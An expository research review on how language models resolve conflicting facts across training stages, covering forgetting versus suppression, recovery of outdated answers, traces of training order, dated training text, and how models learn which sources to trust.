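Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by an average of 37.6 points. Using them for the first fact had no clear effect (−2.4 points, 95 percent confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). Whether the model could still use a fact therefore depended far more on what it learned afterward than on how it had learned that fact. This is some evidence against the idea that models protect well-learned beliefs, although 24 examples are far fewer than pretraining provides for a common fact.

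The size of the weight changes, rather than variety itself, might be the explanation. O'Neill and colleagues point out that training on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. They also tried a training penalty that reduced the overlap between successive weight changes, but the model did not clearly remember more.

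They then checked whether anything remained of the facts that the model could no longer use. For each fact, they tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating it, on a scale where 0 is the original model's value and 1 is the value just after training on the fact. Across three runs with repeated statements, the final model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In these cases, a median of 69 percent of the initial gain in log-probability remained.

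Of the 327 wrong answers that the model gave in these 54 cases, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. The model seems to have retained something of the earlier fact while answering with a newer one.

General damage probably explains part of the forgetting. Even with varied examples, training on the twenty facts lowered the model's average score on unrelated tasks from 81 to 62 percent. But this model could still reason about most of the facts when O'Neill and colleagues put each one back into the prompt, correctly answering 77 percent of the questions that required using it.

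### Forgetting that reverses

An old answer that returns without further training on it would be better evidence of suppression. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, produced such a return in a small transformer. They first trained it on two groups of invented people. Each group had its own list of possible answers to questions about its members, such as their hometowns. They then trained the model only on new people, whose answers all came from the second group's list.

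The model's recall of the first group's hometowns collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The new data didn't contain those hometowns, so the model could not have relearned them during the recovery and must have retained them through the collapse.

Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that all the facts share. Early in the new training, each step pushes the model's internal representations of everyone, old and new, toward the new answers. This hides the first group's hometowns but mostly preserves the differences the model needs to tell people apart. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared shift interferes with predicting their answers, so training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. When the researchers subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's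 output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model with one billion weights. They fine-tuned it on new facts, then removed the single largest direction of change from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts also recovered during ordinary training. When the new facts were about real products, recall never recovered during training, but removing the one direction still brought back most of the old facts, which suggests that they had been suppressed rather than erased.

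This could explain O'Neill and colleagues' results, since training repeatedly on one sentence might push the answers to many kinds of questions toward that sentence. But neither study taught the model a fact and then a later one that contradicted it. The articles naming Lind and those naming Okafor answer the same question about the same company, so training on the second set would probably make large changes specific to the fact about Lind. In Palit and colleagues' account, changes of that kind cause lasting loss. Real contradictions may therefore erase more than these experiments suggest.

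### Outdated answers about office-holders

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for surviving answers in real conflicts. They collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person succeeded another as a head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. They tested four open models that had not been post-trained to answer questions. For each case, they compared the probabilities each model gave the two names after a plain question ("Who is the chairperson of this company?") and after a dated one ("As of 2021, who was the chairperson of this company?").

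They define parametric temporal conflict as a case in which the model favors the older name when the question has no date, but the newer name when it gives a date from the newer person's term. To exclude successors the model had never learned about, they added a recovery filter that passes a record only if the newer name has an average log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question, a probability of about 5 percent per token.

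Hossain and colleagues then tried two prompts on the conflicts that passed the filter. One put a date ("In 2021:") before the plain question, and the other told the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact.

| Model | Records that passed the filter | Conflicts among them | Newer name favored with a date | Newer name favored with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
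| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The figures of 61 to 81 percent cover only cases the researchers selected because a different wording that included a date had already produced the newer answer. They show that a second dated wording usually works too, but not that adding a date fixes most outdated answers.

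Across all 8,746 records, the models favored the older name 53 to 54 percent of the time after a plain question. The dated question switched the preference to the newer name in only 2.4 to 7.3 percent of records. Llama switched most often of the four models, in about one in seven of the cases where it had favored the older name. When the preference didn't switch, the model may never have learned about the successor, or may have needed a stronger hint.

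The paper's totals also imply that the date moved some preferences in the wrong direction, from the newer name to the older one. For the smallest model, about 1.9 percent of records switched this way, almost as many as the 2.4 percent that switched to the newer name. For Llama, about 2.8 percent switched to the older name and 7.3 percent to the newer one. If rewording a question changes weak preferences equally often in both directions, most of the smallest model's apparent conflicts could be noise, but less than half of Llama's could be.

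Results from free answers are less encouraging than those from comparisons between two names. When Hossain and colleagues had the models write answers for a held-out set of conflicts, adding a date produced the newer name only 1 to 15 percent of the time. The models often wrote something useless, such as that Sri Lanka's head of state is the President. Post-trained models would presumably answer more directly, but the researchers left them out because post-training could obscure what the original weights contain.

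The study is about the order of events and doesn't control whether the models learned about the older or the newer office-holder first, so its results can't show whether models favor what they learned first or last. Like Fabre and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues suggest that models may give the older answer because it is more common in the training data.

Adding the date to a question is still an easy fix for developers where it works. It left the model's preference unchanged in 93 to 98 percent of cases without a conflict, so adding it to every question would do fairly little harm. Adding it only where needed would be harder, because a probe that Hossain and colleagues trained to detect conflicts did little better than chance on new companies, countries and teams, and slightly worse than chance for the smallest model.

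### Where the two answers compete

Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a network affect its answer. They run the model on one prompt and save its activations, the numbers each layer passes on. They then run it on a second prompt, replace one activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the network continue as usual. If the answer changes, the saved activation carried enough information to change it.

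Hossain and colleagues saved activations from the dated question and inserted them, one layer at a time, at the last token of the plain question. At the most effective layer, this switched the preference to the newer name in 72 to 85 percent of conflicts. Inserting the activations had almost no effect in roughly the first 60 percent of the layers, then became effective quite suddenly in later layers.

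This shows at which stage information from the date starts to determine the answer, not where the model stores the two names. Part of the result also follows from the method itself. In Llama, the most effective layer was the last one, where a patch replaces everything the model uses to predict the next token, so the patched model necessarily makes the dated question's prediction for the first token of the name. The more informative result is that patches several layers earlier worked nearly as well.

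The researchers also measured the average change that a date causes in the activations, and added it to the plain question's activations. This switched 29 to 62 percent of conflicts to the newer name, but adding a random vector of the same size switched 18 to 31 percent. Many of these preferences must be weak if an arbitrary disturbance can reverse them. In Mistral and Llama, the random vector switched more conflicts than telling the model to be up to date did.

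Pham and colleagues used patching and related methods on their models trained on two conflicting biographies of the same invented people. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to each answer. Using only heads that supported one of the two answers, they then tried to make the model switch:

| Intervention | Switched to the other answer, invented people | Switched to the other answer, real-world facts |
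|---|---|---|
| Turning off heads that support the current answer | 67–99% | 20–51% |
| Amplifying heads that support the other answer | 97–99.8% | 56–87% |

Both interventions are good evidence that the other answer was still in the weights, because neither supplies it from outside. Ordinary patching is weaker evidence. To make a model name a different university for someone, Pham and colleagues patched in activations from a prompt about another person who had attended that university, so the patch could have supplied the answer.

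They also looked for a general set of heads that resolves conflicts, and found none that worked well. This fits their suggestion that the competing facts have separate circuits, and that the answer depends on which circuit the prompt activates more strongly. Their search was fairly crude, so a general mechanism could still exist. If they are right, these models choose between answers without checking whether the answers are compatible.

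However, the models trained on a mixture of the two biographies for 20 or 40 passes, so neither version was followed by a stage of training on only the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an earlier answer usually outlasts a later one.

### Bringing back the answer from before a contradiction

A knowledge edit directly contradicts something the model learned earlier, and the old answer often survives the edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that switches off between 4.5 and 15 percent of the weights in an edited layer. On edits the mask had not been trained on, it made the models favor the original answer again in 68 to 82 percent of cases. The same mask was used for every fact, so it is very unlikely that the mask itself contained the answers.

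Switching off edited weights is close to undoing the edit, though, so this doesn't show that the edited model could produce the old answer with those weights active. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and searched for an input that would bring back the original answers. An input trained on other facts brought back the original answer for most edited facts, and a version made of ordinary text did so for about half.

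These editing methods change only a few layers, so it isn't very surprising that traces of the old answer survive elsewhere in the model. Longer training could change more of it. After Wu and colleagues' contradictory fine-tuning, rewording the question still brought out about half of the original answers. In Slocum and colleagues' models, however, warnings and longer reasoning usually did little to bring back the truth. Either training on synthetic documents had removed more of the original belief, or nobody had found a prompt that brings it back.

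### Whether a trace is enough to count as a belief

A skeptic could accept all these measurements and still deny that the earlier belief survived. The 69 percent figure is especially open to this objection because O'Neill and colleagues measured it on a logarithmic scale. Suppose training raises the probability of a sentence from one in a trillion to one in ten. If 69 percent of that gain remains on the logarithmic scale, the probability is about one in 26,000. The sentence is still tens of millions of times more probable than before training, but about 2,600 times less probable than just after it.

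A sentence can also become more probable without the model retaining the fact it states. The model might only remember that "Zorvathine" is a word, or it might give higher probability to short statements about strange materials in general. A better test would compare the original sentence with one saying that Zorvathine melts when heated. If the model had retained the fact, only the original should have stayed unusually probable. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, that they tested one sentence per fact, and that they haven't shown that the forgotten facts can be recovered.

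The skeptic seems right about these cases. A model that fails every question about Zorvathine no longer believes the claim in any useful sense. The higher likelihood shows at most that later training did not return the model to its original state.

Palit and colleagues' model started giving the right answers again, and the edited models returned to their original answers, so these results are harder to dismiss as a faint trace. But the experiments tested recall of an answer, and a model could recall Lind's name without using it to draft a letter or defending it against an objection. They show that later training often leaves information about an earlier claim in the weights, but not that a whole belief remains.

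Relearning speed would provide another test. People can relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, which suggests that some of it remained in memory, and Palit and colleagues note that neural networks show the same effect. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on articles naming Lind and then on articles naming Okafor, and train a second copy only on the Okafor articles. Once both copies were equally confident in Okafor, the experimenter would train them on the same few articles about Lind. If the first copy switched to Lind sooner, it had kept something from its earlier training. The experimenter could then ask both copies questions that depend on who the chair is, to see whether the first had recovered the belief that Lind is the chair or only a tendency to produce the name.

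## Whether models can tell what came later and which source to trust

If a model's weights still contain both Lind and Okafor, the model could choose between them by how recent each claim is and how good its source was. The view that order is only evidence requires models to choose this way. To do so, a model has to register the time and source of what it learns, then use that information when claims conflict. Registering the information doesn't guarantee using it, so the two abilities need separate tests.

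### A trace of training order

In *Fresh in memory*, the six-stage fine-tuning experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a record of when the model learned something. They used questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. To stop the model from using what it already knew, they replaced each name with a random string, so a question about Cleopatra might become one about "xyzab". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on one group at a time, with five passes through each group's data.

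They then asked the model a new kind of question about each string, such as what it means, and recorded the activations. Along one direction in activation space, the average activations for the six groups fell in the exact order of training. Four separate runs with different strings gave nearly the same direction. This suggests the direction already existed in the pretrained model, since otherwise each run would probably have produced its own.

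Averages can hide overlap, so the researchers also trained probes to classify individual people by group. A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test used people the model had learned about but the probe hadn't been trained on. Neighboring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in a Llama model with eight billion weights. When a model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than chance, as expected.

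A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model can access it. To test whether it can, the researchers took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it to identify which stage a string came from. It was right about 79.8 percent of the strings held out of this extra training, so a model can be trained to report the order of its training.

The model may be more confident about what it learned recently, and that confidence probably accounts for some of the signal the probes detect, but not most of it in the forms the researchers measured. They tested this by selecting examples so that early and late groups had matching distributions of several properties, including activation size and the uncertainty of the model's next prediction. At eight of the last ten token positions, this lowered the probes' accuracy no more than discarding the same amount of data at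 random. Matching the model's confidence over longer continuations lowered accuracy by several points at most positions.

### Recency and amount of training

The trace could reflect either the first or the last time the model was trained on something. To test this, the researchers trained the model on one of the six groups again, as a seventh stage. That group moved to the most recent end of the line, though it should have stayed in place if the trace recorded the first time. Some of the groups in between also changed places.

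The amount of training also affects where a group falls. When one group got fifteen passes instead of five, it moved further toward the recent end. The six groups stayed in the right order, but the researchers expect that thirty passes in one stage followed by three in the next could reverse that order. A model using this trace could therefore mistake a heavily repeated old claim for a recent one.

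In another test, the model made thirty more passes through all six groups shuffled together, so that every group was equally recent. The probe's accuracy in telling the first group from the last fell to about 63 percent, mostly in the first few passes, but the averages stayed in their original order. In a version with more natural text, accuracy fell from about 80 to about 60 percent. Recency alone can't explain why the probe could still partly distinguish the groups. The distinction may have lasted because the mixed training didn't reward the model for erasing it when it had no effect on predictions.

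### Whether the trace could settle a conflict

None of this shows that models use the trace to choose between conflicting claims. Each string appeared in one stage, with one consistent set of facts, so the model never had to choose. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use the trace when answering ordinary questions, and they leave conflicting training data to future work.

The 90 percent figure is for recognizing when the model learned about a person. In the Lind and Okafor example, the same company appears in both stages, so recognizing that the model trained on that company recently doesn't favor either name. The model would need to recognize which claim came later.

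The closest test included every person in both stages but asked different questions in each, perhaps about birth dates in one and occupations in the other. Probes identified which stage a question came from with only about 60 percent accuracy, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

Sixty percent accuracy is weak evidence. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, it favors the correct order by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for 90 percent. Training order is also an imperfect guide to date. Let a be the probability that the model reads the training order correctly, and let q again be the probability that the article later in training is the more recent one. If these errors are independent,

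P(the article that seems later is newer) = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q = 0.8, this gives 0.74 when a is 0.9 and 0.56 when a is 0.6. In the second case, a model that relied on the trace to decide who chairs a company would do little better than guessing.

To test directly whether models use the recency direction, an experimenter could take a model trained on conflicting claims, shift its activations along that direction while it answers, and see whether the answers change. If models treat training order as evidence about time, the shift should affect answers about office-holders much more than answers about birthplaces.

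### Writing dates into the training text

Developers can avoid relying on a faint trace by putting the date in the text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* was an early test of this, using T5, an older Google model, and news articles from 2010 to 2018. The researchers trained one model on shuffled articles with no dates, another on the same articles with a prefix such as "year: 2014", and nine more on one year of articles each. They then tested the models on facts that change, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

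| Training | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, with dates | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gain from dates is small, and part of it is automatic, because a model that gets no date has no information about which year's answer to give. The undated model often named whoever had been most prominent over the whole period. It did better than the yearly models on long-lasting facts and worse on facts that lasted less than five years.

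Dates helped more with later updates. The dated model could learn from new articles in a thirtieth of the training steps needed to retrain it from scratch, with similar accuracy and without losing older knowledge. A plausible reason is that dated reports from different years needn't contradict each other. Prioritized merging can accept such reports together for the same reason.

Other researchers have built dates into the model's architecture. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes one method that adds timestamps to the attention mechanism.

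Models also pick up a rough idea of the present date without any special labels. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred this date from how models associate years with verb tenses. Across 13 models, the inferred date was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. For OLMo2-1B, whose data ends in December 2023, the method gave 2023. An older method, based on how well a model predicts text from different dates, gave October 2018. The inferred year also shifted when a later stage of pretraining used different data. A rough idea of the present date could help a model judge how old a dated claim is, but it doesn't supply a date for a claim that lacks one.

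### Training in date order

Developers could also present the text in date order, which needn't make the model worse overall. Fabre and colleagues found that models trained chronologically matched those trained on shuffled text in general language understanding and common knowledge, and were more precise about when facts were true.

Zhao and Zhu found that training on dated text in date order can keep a model from learning to use the dates. Suppose half of a company's articles are from 2019 and name Lind, and half are from 2024 and name Okafor. In shuffled text, the date is the only way to predict which name comes next. In date order, the model sees a long run of articles that all name Lind, then a long run that all name Okafor. It can predict the name well by repeating the recent answer, so reading the date helps little.

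Zhao and Zhu measure this benefit over a stretch of training data as

R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

V is the answer, I identifies the person and the question, and Y is the year. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, so R measures how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the answer. In the example, R is 1 bit for a shuffled stretch with equal numbers of both kinds of article, and 0 for a stretch that names only Lind.

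Their invented biographies showed the same pattern. In date order, successive records of one person had the same answer about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent after shuffling. The year added at most 0.01 bits of information per record in date order and 0.69 bits in shuffled text. Activation patching also showed that the model trained on shuffled text used the year early and strongly, while the model trained in date order relied on it much less. This helps explain why the chronological model did poorly on past years, even though every training sentence had a date.

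In a mixed design, Zhao and Zhu shuffled the dated records of earlier years and kept each person's recent records in order. This was the only arrangement they tested that gave high accuracy both on questions about past years and on undated questions about the present. Models trained this way also needed 16 to 44 percent fewer steps to learn a correction than models trained on a fully shuffled version of the same data, and the corrections damaged 5 to 57 percent fewer of the historical facts about other people.

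They tried something similar on Gemma-2-9B-it, an existing Google model. Brief further training raised its accuracy on undated questions about current facts from 42 to 98 percent. The model then needed fewer steps to learn corrections than either the original model or a copy trained on the same records in shuffled order.

This approach looks promising for facts that change. But the model gives current answers to undated questions because the developer put the newest records last, not because the model checks which record is newest. It would probably favor a false record in the same way if that record came last. The biographies also had complete and accurate dates, which most web pages lack.

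### Learning which sources to trust

The best evidence that training can teach a model to discount a source comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which first appeared in 2023. They again replaced famous names with random strings, and added definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. The first word, "qwerty", was a tag that stood for a source. Because the tags were also random strings, the model could learn what they meant only from the fine-tuning data.

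The main experiment fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages:

| Stage | Tag | Definitions | Training questions about the same strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reliable | Name the right person | Answers agree with the definitions |
| One | Unreliable | Name the wrong person | Answers contradict the definitions |
| Two | Reliable | Name the right person | None |
| Two | Unreliable | Name the right person | None |
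| Two | New | Name the right person | None |

The definitions and the questions were in separate documents, so to learn that a tag was unreliable, the model had to connect a definition saying abc was Socrates with answers that didn't fit Socrates.

Stage two used new strings and new people, and the definitions were equally accurate whatever their tag. The model still answered later questions better when a definition had the reliable tag than the unreliable one. It predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it hadn't just memorized one kind better. Stage one had changed how much the model learned from similar sentences in stage two. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about how to learn, though nobody designed the training to teach this.

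The difference was small for ordinary questions, such as what xyz did for a living, and larger when the researchers asked directly for xyz's name. It grew as the tags predicted accuracy better, and disappeared when each tag was right half the time. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model relied on them too much. It accepted false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions about those strings showed which definitions were true.

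The effect became noticeable in models with about one billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared in a small language model trained from scratch and in an image classifier, so it isn't specific to pretrained language models.

One possible mechanism is gradient alignment. After stage one, the gradient for a definition with the reliable tag was more similar in direction to the gradients for the corresponding answers, so a training step on the definition would also improve the answers. If this is the mechanism, earlier training on a source can change what a gradient step does, even though the training procedure includes no check of the source. It is unclear why the gradients align.

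### The new tag and the missing record of the source

The researchers couldn't explain why the model, when asked directly for the names, did better on definitions with the new tag than on definitions with the reliable one. A model that had learned to trust the reliable tag should have trusted an unknown source less. Stage one may have mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain why the reliable tag did worse than one with no track record. When the researchers trained on the data from both stages together, the reliable tag did better than the new one, so the anomaly may depend on splitting the training into stages.

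The model also seems not to store which source a string came from. In the standard setup, a probe of the model's activations couldn't identify which tag had introduced a string. The probe succeeded when the string came before the tag in the definition, but the standard setup produced the learning effect even though the probe failed there. The model therefore probably discounts a source while learning from it, instead of looking up the source when it answers.

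Models carry a readable trace of how recently they learned something, but there is no evidence that they use it to settle conflicts. A source's reliability clearly affects what they learn, though in the standard setup they keep no readable record of the source. A model that discounts sources only during learning couldn't reduce a website's influence after finding out that the site was unreliable. Researchers could test whether models have this limitation by training them on the tagged definitions first and only afterward showing them which tag was reliable.

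Later work supports the basic finding. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues with the same result, and suggests that models infer a source's reliability from how well its claims explain other training data, much as a careful reader would.

But the effect needs a consistent label and a track record, and ordinary pretraining provides little of either. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, notes that models usually train on documents without information about their sources, so they must rely mainly on superficial differences in style. It describes earlier attempts to add labels such as web addresses as small proofs of concept. This may help explain why apparent credibility made so little difference to the synthetic documents Slocum and colleagues used. Even when a document attributes a claim to a respected institute, the model may never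 have learned that the institute's name predicts accuracy.

### Judging sources named in a prompt

Models can show some knowledge of sources when asked directly. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models also use that knowledge. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a particular news outlet had given a different number, and asked for its updated answer. A sensible reader would usually move their answer further toward the number if it came from a more reliable outlet.

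The models barely favored reliable outlets over unreliable ones. When two outlets of different reliability made the same kind of claim, the models shifted their answers further toward the more reliable outlet's claim only 51 to 52 percent of the time. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. The test may understate how well models can distinguish reliable outlets, because a model already confident in the correct number would be unlikely to shift toward any outlet's claim. But the models often abandoned correct answers, so confidence can't fully explain the result.

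In another condition, the researchers asked the models to rate each outlet's reliability before answering again, which shows separately whether models can judge reliability and whether they use that judgment. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a composite of expert ratings, and the amount they changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. The models' judgments were therefore moderately accurate, but their answers reflected those judgments only moderately. Asking for the ratings helped somewhat, which suggests that models often fail to consider reliability unless prompted.

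None of the 13 models is current, but the newer and larger ones were no better than the others at favoring reliable outlets. They were better at moving toward true claims and away from false ones, perhaps because better reasoning makes it easier to tell whether a number is plausible.

Even telling a model how accurate a source is doesn't ensure that the model will weigh it correctly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer and its supposed accuracy. With four options, a predictor that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than chance, so its answer should make no difference. A predictor that is never right should make a model less likely to choose its answer. Both models moved substantially toward the predictor's answer in both cases. They also moved further, on average, for a predictor with 1 percent accuracy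 than for one with 5 percent.

Training on track records may work better than relying on names or percentages. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which models learned to adjust their trust in other agents based on past interactions. It also notes that a single rating can mislead, because a source may be reliable on some subjects and not others.

All these tests put the source's name and its claim together in the prompt. They don't measure how much a model would learn from the same outlet during training. Still, when a model fails to use a source's rating that is in the prompt, there is little reason to expect it to weigh sources carefully once their names are no longer there.

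### How inconsistent text affects trust in the prompt

A model can also learn how much to rely on its prompt compared with its weights. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Most of the training documents described each person twice in different words. In the second description, a model could predict a fact by recalling it from earlier training or by copying it from the first description.

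When the two descriptions always agreed, the models learned to copy, and they later followed prompts even when these contradicted facts they knew well. This preference reversed when the researchers changed 1 percent of the facts in the first description and left the second one correct. The models still copied early in training, but they increasingly relied on their weights once they knew the facts well.

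A good reader would do roughly the same. If the earlier text is right 99 percent of the time, the model should copy it until its own recall is more than 99 percent accurate. Ordinary next-token prediction can therefore teach a model to compare two sources by their past accuracy, without anyone labeling either one.

The same change had a serious side effect. The models became worse at using a prompt about people they had never encountered, where they had nothing in the weights to rely on. Making some people appear much more often than others in training prevented much of this, because the rare people kept copying useful. The table gives the share of questions about unfamiliar people that models answered correctly from the prompt at the end of training:

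| Facts changed in the first description | All people equally common | Some people much more common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

When some people appeared in the training data more often than others and 1 percent of the information was inconsistent, the models relied on their weights for people who appeared often and on the prompt for people who appeared rarely. Uneven frequencies alone didn't produce this pattern. Kim and colleagues warn that removing too much repetition and inconsistency from training data could make models worse at resolving conflicts.

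Pythia checkpoints showed a similar pattern, favoring information in the prompt early in pretraining and information in their weights later. Many other features of real web text could contribute to this, so the small experiments are better evidence about the cause.

Later training can also reverse the preference. The largest Pythia model the researchers tested gave the answer stored in its weights in 87 percent of conflicts before they fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and in 18 percent afterward. For OLMo-7B, another open model, the figure fell from 55 to 21 percent. Instruction data typically trains models to use whatever the user provides, which is useful when a user supplies a current document about Okafor. But a general habit of trusting the prompt would also make the model more likely to accept a hoax.
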